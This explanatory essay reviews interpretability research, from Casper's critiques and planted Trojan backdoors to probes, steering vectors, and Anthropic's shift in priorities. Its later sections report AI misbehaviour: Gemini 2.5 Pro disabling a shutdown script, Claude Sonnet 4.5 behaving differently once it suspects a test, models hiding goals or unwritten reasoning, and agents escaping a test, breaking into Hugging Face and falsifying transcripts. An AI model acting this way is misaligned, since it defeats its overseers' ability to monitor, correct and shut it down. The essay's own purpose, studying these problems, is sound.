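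A paragraph is too strict a limit for an explanation of a large neural network. The explanation could be as long as a reference manual, provided that people can find their way around it. Accountants use the tax code by looking up the part they need, though nobody holds all of it in mind.

One proposal from a forum discussion is to measure this by how much of a model's performance people could recover with a manual of a given length. As a made-up example, suppose a model has 100 billion weights and a loss of 2, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 13.5% on (geometric) average. Suppose also that people using a 300-kilobyte manual, or roughly 50,000 words, could reach a loss of 2.5, which means a probability of about 8%. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 200 gigabytes, so the manual is about 670,000 times smaller. Nobody has written such a manual for a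 large language model.

The necessary length of a manual depends on what its readers already know. "It does long division here" is a full explanation for someone who learned long division at school. A manual could cover a vast number of memorised facts by referring readers to an encyclopedia. This weakens the argument that a short explanation would imply a small model, because a smaller model would still have to store everything the manual takes for granted.

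Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model with 160 million weights, with explanations in English. They first trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the layer's neurons. Another language model then used a one-sentence explanation of each feature to predict how active it would be. When these predictions replaced all the real activations, Pythia did about as badly as when the researchers set the neurons' output to zero.

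The main problem was that the explanations marked too many inactive features as active. Only 32 features should be active at a time. Ruling out 99% of the inactive ones would still leave more than 300 switched on by mistake, and the explanations ruled out only about 80%. An explanation can therefore look quite good by itself and still be useless in a working model alongside thousands of others. Goodfire's 2026 descriptions replaced individual neurons much more successfully, but that is an easier test than replacing a whole layer.

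Hendrycks and Hiscott's last premise is that any summary loses edge cases, which are often where the risks are. This is the best supported part of their argument. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet missed rare concepts, and the attribution graph failed on a strangely written malicious request. Such gaps matter most for the kind of guarantee Olah hoped for.

### Lessons from neuroscience, and alien concepts

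Neuroscience is a discouraging precedent. After decades of work by a research community orders of magnitude larger than interpretability's, it still can't explain the brain in anything like the detail that AI safety might need. Olah told 80,000 Hours that this was a real concern, but argued that interpretability researchers have large advantages. They can record every neuron on any input and know the exact strength of every connection, while neuroscientists can usually record only a few neurons for a limited number of stimuli and usually lack a full map of the brain's connections.

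Image networks reuse the same neuron at every position in a picture, so they may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network. This makes them easier to study than brains, but it doesn't narrow the gap between a network with 50,000 weights and one with 175 billion, because those counts already include each shared weight only once.

Olah's reply is convincing on the difficulty of getting data. However, Anthropic had complete access to Claude 3.5 Haiku and still found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. For neural networks, the hard part is making sense of the data. Goodfire is more hopeful, arguing that biology has made remarkable progress with much poorer access to the systems it studies.

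Another worry is that if models become smarter than people, they might think in concepts that people can't grasp. Olah answered with an argument from the designer Bret Victor. People can't hear ultrasound, but they can see it on an oscilloscope connected to a microphone, and tools might similarly make unfamiliar thoughts accessible. Olah added that image models were already better than he was at telling dog breeds apart, and that he had learned from studying them.

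Dog breeds are an easy case, because a person can see the difference once someone points it out. The detectors for boundaries between fine and smooth textures are slightly better evidence, because Olah had never heard of anyone predicting them, yet they made sense as soon as researchers found them. Still, people can only report the concepts they recognise. An alien concept would probably look like an arbitrary mixture, as the cat-and-car neuron did until Cammarata's team thought of a V shape.

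Olah accepted that models might become easier to understand as their concepts get crisper, and then harder again once those concepts go beyond what people can follow. He didn't know where that point would be, but thought that understanding systems at the human level and somewhat above it would already be a big win for safety.

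## Whether understanding makes AI safer

A correct and complete account of a large model would make people safer only if they could do something with it. Researchers disagree about how soon they should require interpretability work to be useful in this way. Olah treats interpretability as a kind of natural science, and judges a claim such as "this neuron detects curves" by whether it's true. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a series of twelve posts in 2023 that people should judge interpretability tools by whether engineers can solve real problems with them.

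Casper agreed that Cammarata and his colleagues had left little room for doubt about how the curve detector circuits work. But no engineer needed that explanation, and Olah himself had said in 2021 that he had no compelling example of interpretability improving a model.

### Casper's charges

Casper thought the field relied too much on cherry-picked examples. A large network has so many neurons and weights that anyone who looks long enough will find a few that seem to have a neat explanation. It is also easy to find a part of a network that performs a given task. Researchers have even "trained" networks just by deleting the weights that don't help, so a part that works in isolation may not be what the whole network uses for that task.

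One of Casper's examples was the cat-and-car neuron. Casper called the idea that it has unrelated functions a great hypothesis, but said the evidence didn't show that this was a complete account. That caution looks justified now that Cammarata interprets the neuron as a V detector.

Casper also criticised the choice of problems. Researchers mostly studied small networks doing tasks for which a person could easily write a program, which made the mechanism easy to guess. But people use deep learning for tasks where they can't write the program, so the failures of advanced AI are unlikely to have such simple mechanisms. Each explanation also took experts a great deal of work. Casper concluded that automating the search for explanations was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

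A reader replied that full automation was too strict a requirement, and that human effort only needed to grow much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size. With logarithmic growth, going from the 50,000 weights of Olah's best-understood circuit to GPT-3's 175 billion would multiply the work by about 2.4, compared with 3.5 million if it grew in proportion to size.

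Casper's main complaint was that the research had produced almost no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. People could show that a tool is useful by using it to predict how a system handles new inputs, to guide edits that change what the system does, or to replace the system with something simpler. Olah's hand-written curve detectors nearly pass the last test, though only for a small piece of a network.

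Casper also doubted that researchers would reach Olah's best outcome, in which they can say that a model will never deliberately do some bad thing. Networks regularly behave unexpectedly after input changes too small for a person to notice. Other researchers had spent years working on formal guarantees about networks, and their methods hadn't reached mainstream engineering either.

### Planted problems with known answers

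Casper and several colleagues used Trojans to test tools on something closer to a real problem. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally except that it labels any photograph containing a particular sticker as a frog. Casper considered a network with a Trojan technically very similar to a model that secretly intends to betray its developers, because in both cases the trigger is hard to find during development and a substantial amount of circuitry produces the bad behaviour.

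Researchers planted Trojans in an image classifier and tested whether existing tools helped people identify the triggers. Some tools helped much more than others, and there was a lot of room for improvement. Because the researchers knew the triggers, they could reject explanations that were plausible but wrong. But a behaviour planted on purpose may be easier to isolate than one that arose by itself in training.

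Casper also challenged mechanistic researchers to recover the programs that had labeled the training data of two small networks. One network handled images of handwritten digits, and the other was a single-layer transformer (the design that language models use). Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both problems within about three months. Because a critic had chosen the problems, this was a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking. It did less to answer the other charges, since Casper acknowledged that these were still toy problems.

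In the comments, another reader defended the synthetic images that researchers use to see what a neuron detects. If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show dogs on grass, researchers can't tell from them whether it detects the dogs or the grass, but an image optimised to activate the neuron might show which. Casper agreed that synthetic images can add information in some cases, but cited an experiment in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images.

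Casper applied the same standard in later posts. In 2024, Casper admired the experiments in Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet but found the results disappointing. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped, and Casper welcomed the result as a proof of concept.

### The probe that beat the autoencoder

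Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and eventually tested them in the way Casper had recommended. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages that were not in the training data.

The rival method was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each of a model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the message if the total is above a threshold. The team's alternative did the same with a small number of autoencoder features. Because those features were supposed to represent meaningful concepts, the researchers expected this version to work better on unfamiliar messages.

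The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar messages. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its own training examples. One with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar messages. The team also got poor results when it tried to use autoencoders to make a model forget things.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* looked back on this work in December 2025. The team had measured how accurately and sparsely an autoencoder could reconstruct activations, and couldn't say what a lower but still non-zero error meant. They learned far more from trying to use the features. They still consider autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but a good set of labelled examples works better when a researcher already knows what to study.

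A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, which is a serious limitation if developers have never seen the behaviour they are worried about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested whether a model's neurons could be used without such examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours and helped explain why most of the "unlearning" methods in the study seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tested only the model's answers could easily have thought the knowledge was gone.

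### Advice for impatient researchers

The DeepMind team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that problem. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress.

Researchers try the easiest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model at all, and develop new methods only when the simple ones have failed. They may also explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Afterwards, the researchers look for a task that confirms what they think they have learned, and if they can't find one, they move on.

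The team's study of shutdown resistance shows why it likes simple methods. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers didn't need interpretability tools to explain or stop this behaviour. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

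In another case, reading the model's output wasn't enough. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic put it in 100 scenarios built to tempt it into misbehaving. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that it never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know what it would do without that suspicion.

Researchers compared the model's activations on pairs of sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. They used the difference as a direction, called a steering vector, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then voiced less suspicion, and with some vectors it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0% and 5%. Random directions had neither effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

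Even so, the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved about 11% of the time. Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, so the result isn't evidence that the model was scheming. But the original score of zero was misleading, and researchers needed access to the model's internals to find that out.

This is the kind of case Olah lacked in 2021, though it's weaker evidence for his method than it looks. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders didn't beat it. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model and had not reverse engineered a circuit. Google DeepMind concluded that skill in working with a model's internals can be useful even to people who don't understand them deeply.

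Success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test but miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the real goal.

The time limits can also end a promising project too early. One project under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with a vague question about what the "Assistant" character in a language model is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that corresponded to that character. A two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind researchers think Lindsey's team can explore this way because it has early access to new models and good research taste, which most people don't have.

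### What a test of usefulness can miss

Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote that Nanda now thought the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Nanda's team is a little less certain, because it can't rule out that complete reverse engineering would work with more time and money. It calls this one bet among several, much as Olah did when he argued for a portfolio, but thinks an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

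In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei hoped that people who could see inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. They could also put better limits on its possible errors, which would allow its use where a few mistakes would be very harmful. Opacity is already a legal barrier in mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

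A steering vector can show that a model behaves badly under some conditions, but it can't identify every way to trigger that behaviour, which is what blocking every jailbreak requires. The case for ambitious interpretability is therefore stronger when a safety claim has to be more complete.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more generally that it's nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would affect the world, and would have done even worse if they had considered only plans that could work within ten years.

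That is a good argument against demanding applications too early. But people remember Newton and forget the many others whose curiosity led nowhere, so we can't infer much from his success about how useful curiosity is on average. The DeepMind team's rule is also looser than the objection implies. For work aimed at understanding, the proxy task can be a prediction that might turn out false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. Newton's mechanics passed tests of that kind long before anyone built a rocket.

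The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a stronger complaint. Interpretability methods require extra resources, and pragmatists compare them with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. Researchers therefore keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help people understand the model. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says neither scores well nor helps people understand.

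*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method for putting a language model's activations into words. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. In tests with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that had the tool did better than agents without it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

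So the method does score well on at least one practical task. The post makes a stronger case about understanding. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the describing model may make things up, because training rewards it only for helping the other copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, but an auditor in a hurry might not.

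### Anthropic narrows its aims

Anthropic, which had made the largest public bet on full understanding, changed its priorities a year after DeepMind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reported that the team had previously aimed mainly to understand all of a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts, but that over the previous year it had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

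Developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, monitors will have to read the activations.

Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey's team has spent a lot of its time on such cases. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models.

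An incident at OpenAI shows how much investigators can miss. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry notes that the agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts, and that METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and their 91-page report doesn't contain the word "interpretability". Casper's complaint that engineers with real problems rarely use interpretability tools still applied three years later.

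*深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's update, says that Anthropic considers tools for reading activations too unreliable to be the main safeguard, though they can catch problems that other monitors miss. How much they add depends on how often they miss the same problems as the other monitors. Suppose that reading a model's output catches 80% of problems and reading its activations catches 50%. If their failures are independent, 10% of problems get past both. If reading activations catches only problems that reading the output also catches, 20% get past both.

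Anthropic will keep doing some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training to new situations, but at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly through the smallest parts. 新浪网 connects this to the company's earlier studies of emotion concepts, introspection and personas in its models, and of a "global workspace", a set of internal representations that a model can use in reasoning and put into words. This approach is closer to the top-down science that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended for complex systems.

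The change could mean that the original bet is failing. The DeepMind team said it was disappointed by progress on ambitious interpretability, and 新浪网 writes that researchers have gradually realised that fully reverse engineering a large model may be impossible in the near term. But the neuron studies of November 2026 were some of the most encouraging results the ambitious programme had ever had, so the evidence probably didn't turn decisively against it that same year.

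The bet may instead have already produced a smaller benefit. The audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 look like the more modest outcomes Olah described, in which tools catch some problems in time for developers to respond. But steering vectors and natural language autoencoders don't depend on taking a network apart circuit by circuit. Much of the credit for this benefit belongs to the people who trained as researchers by pursuing the bet, and to their habit of looking inside models, rather than to the method Olah bet on.

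Lindsey's own reasons fit best with a third explanation, that the bet would now take too long. A short deadline can make an ambitious project a bad choice even if its chance of eventual success hasn't changed. In the invented example below, full understanding takes eight years, has a 10% chance of working and would be worth 100. A modest tool takes one year, is certain to work and would be worth 2. Neither is worth anything if transformative AI arrives before it is finished.

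| Yearly chance that transformative AI arrives | Expected value of full understanding | Expected value of the modest tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 1.2 |

At 10% a year, the ambitious project is worth more than twice as much as the modest one. At 40%, it is worth only about a seventh as much as the modest one, even though interpretability is no harder. If AI agents sped up the research and cut the ambitious project from eight years to two, its value at 40% a year would rise to 3.6, and it would again be the better choice.

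Developers are still far from being able to rule out misalignment. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will get weaker as models become more capable.
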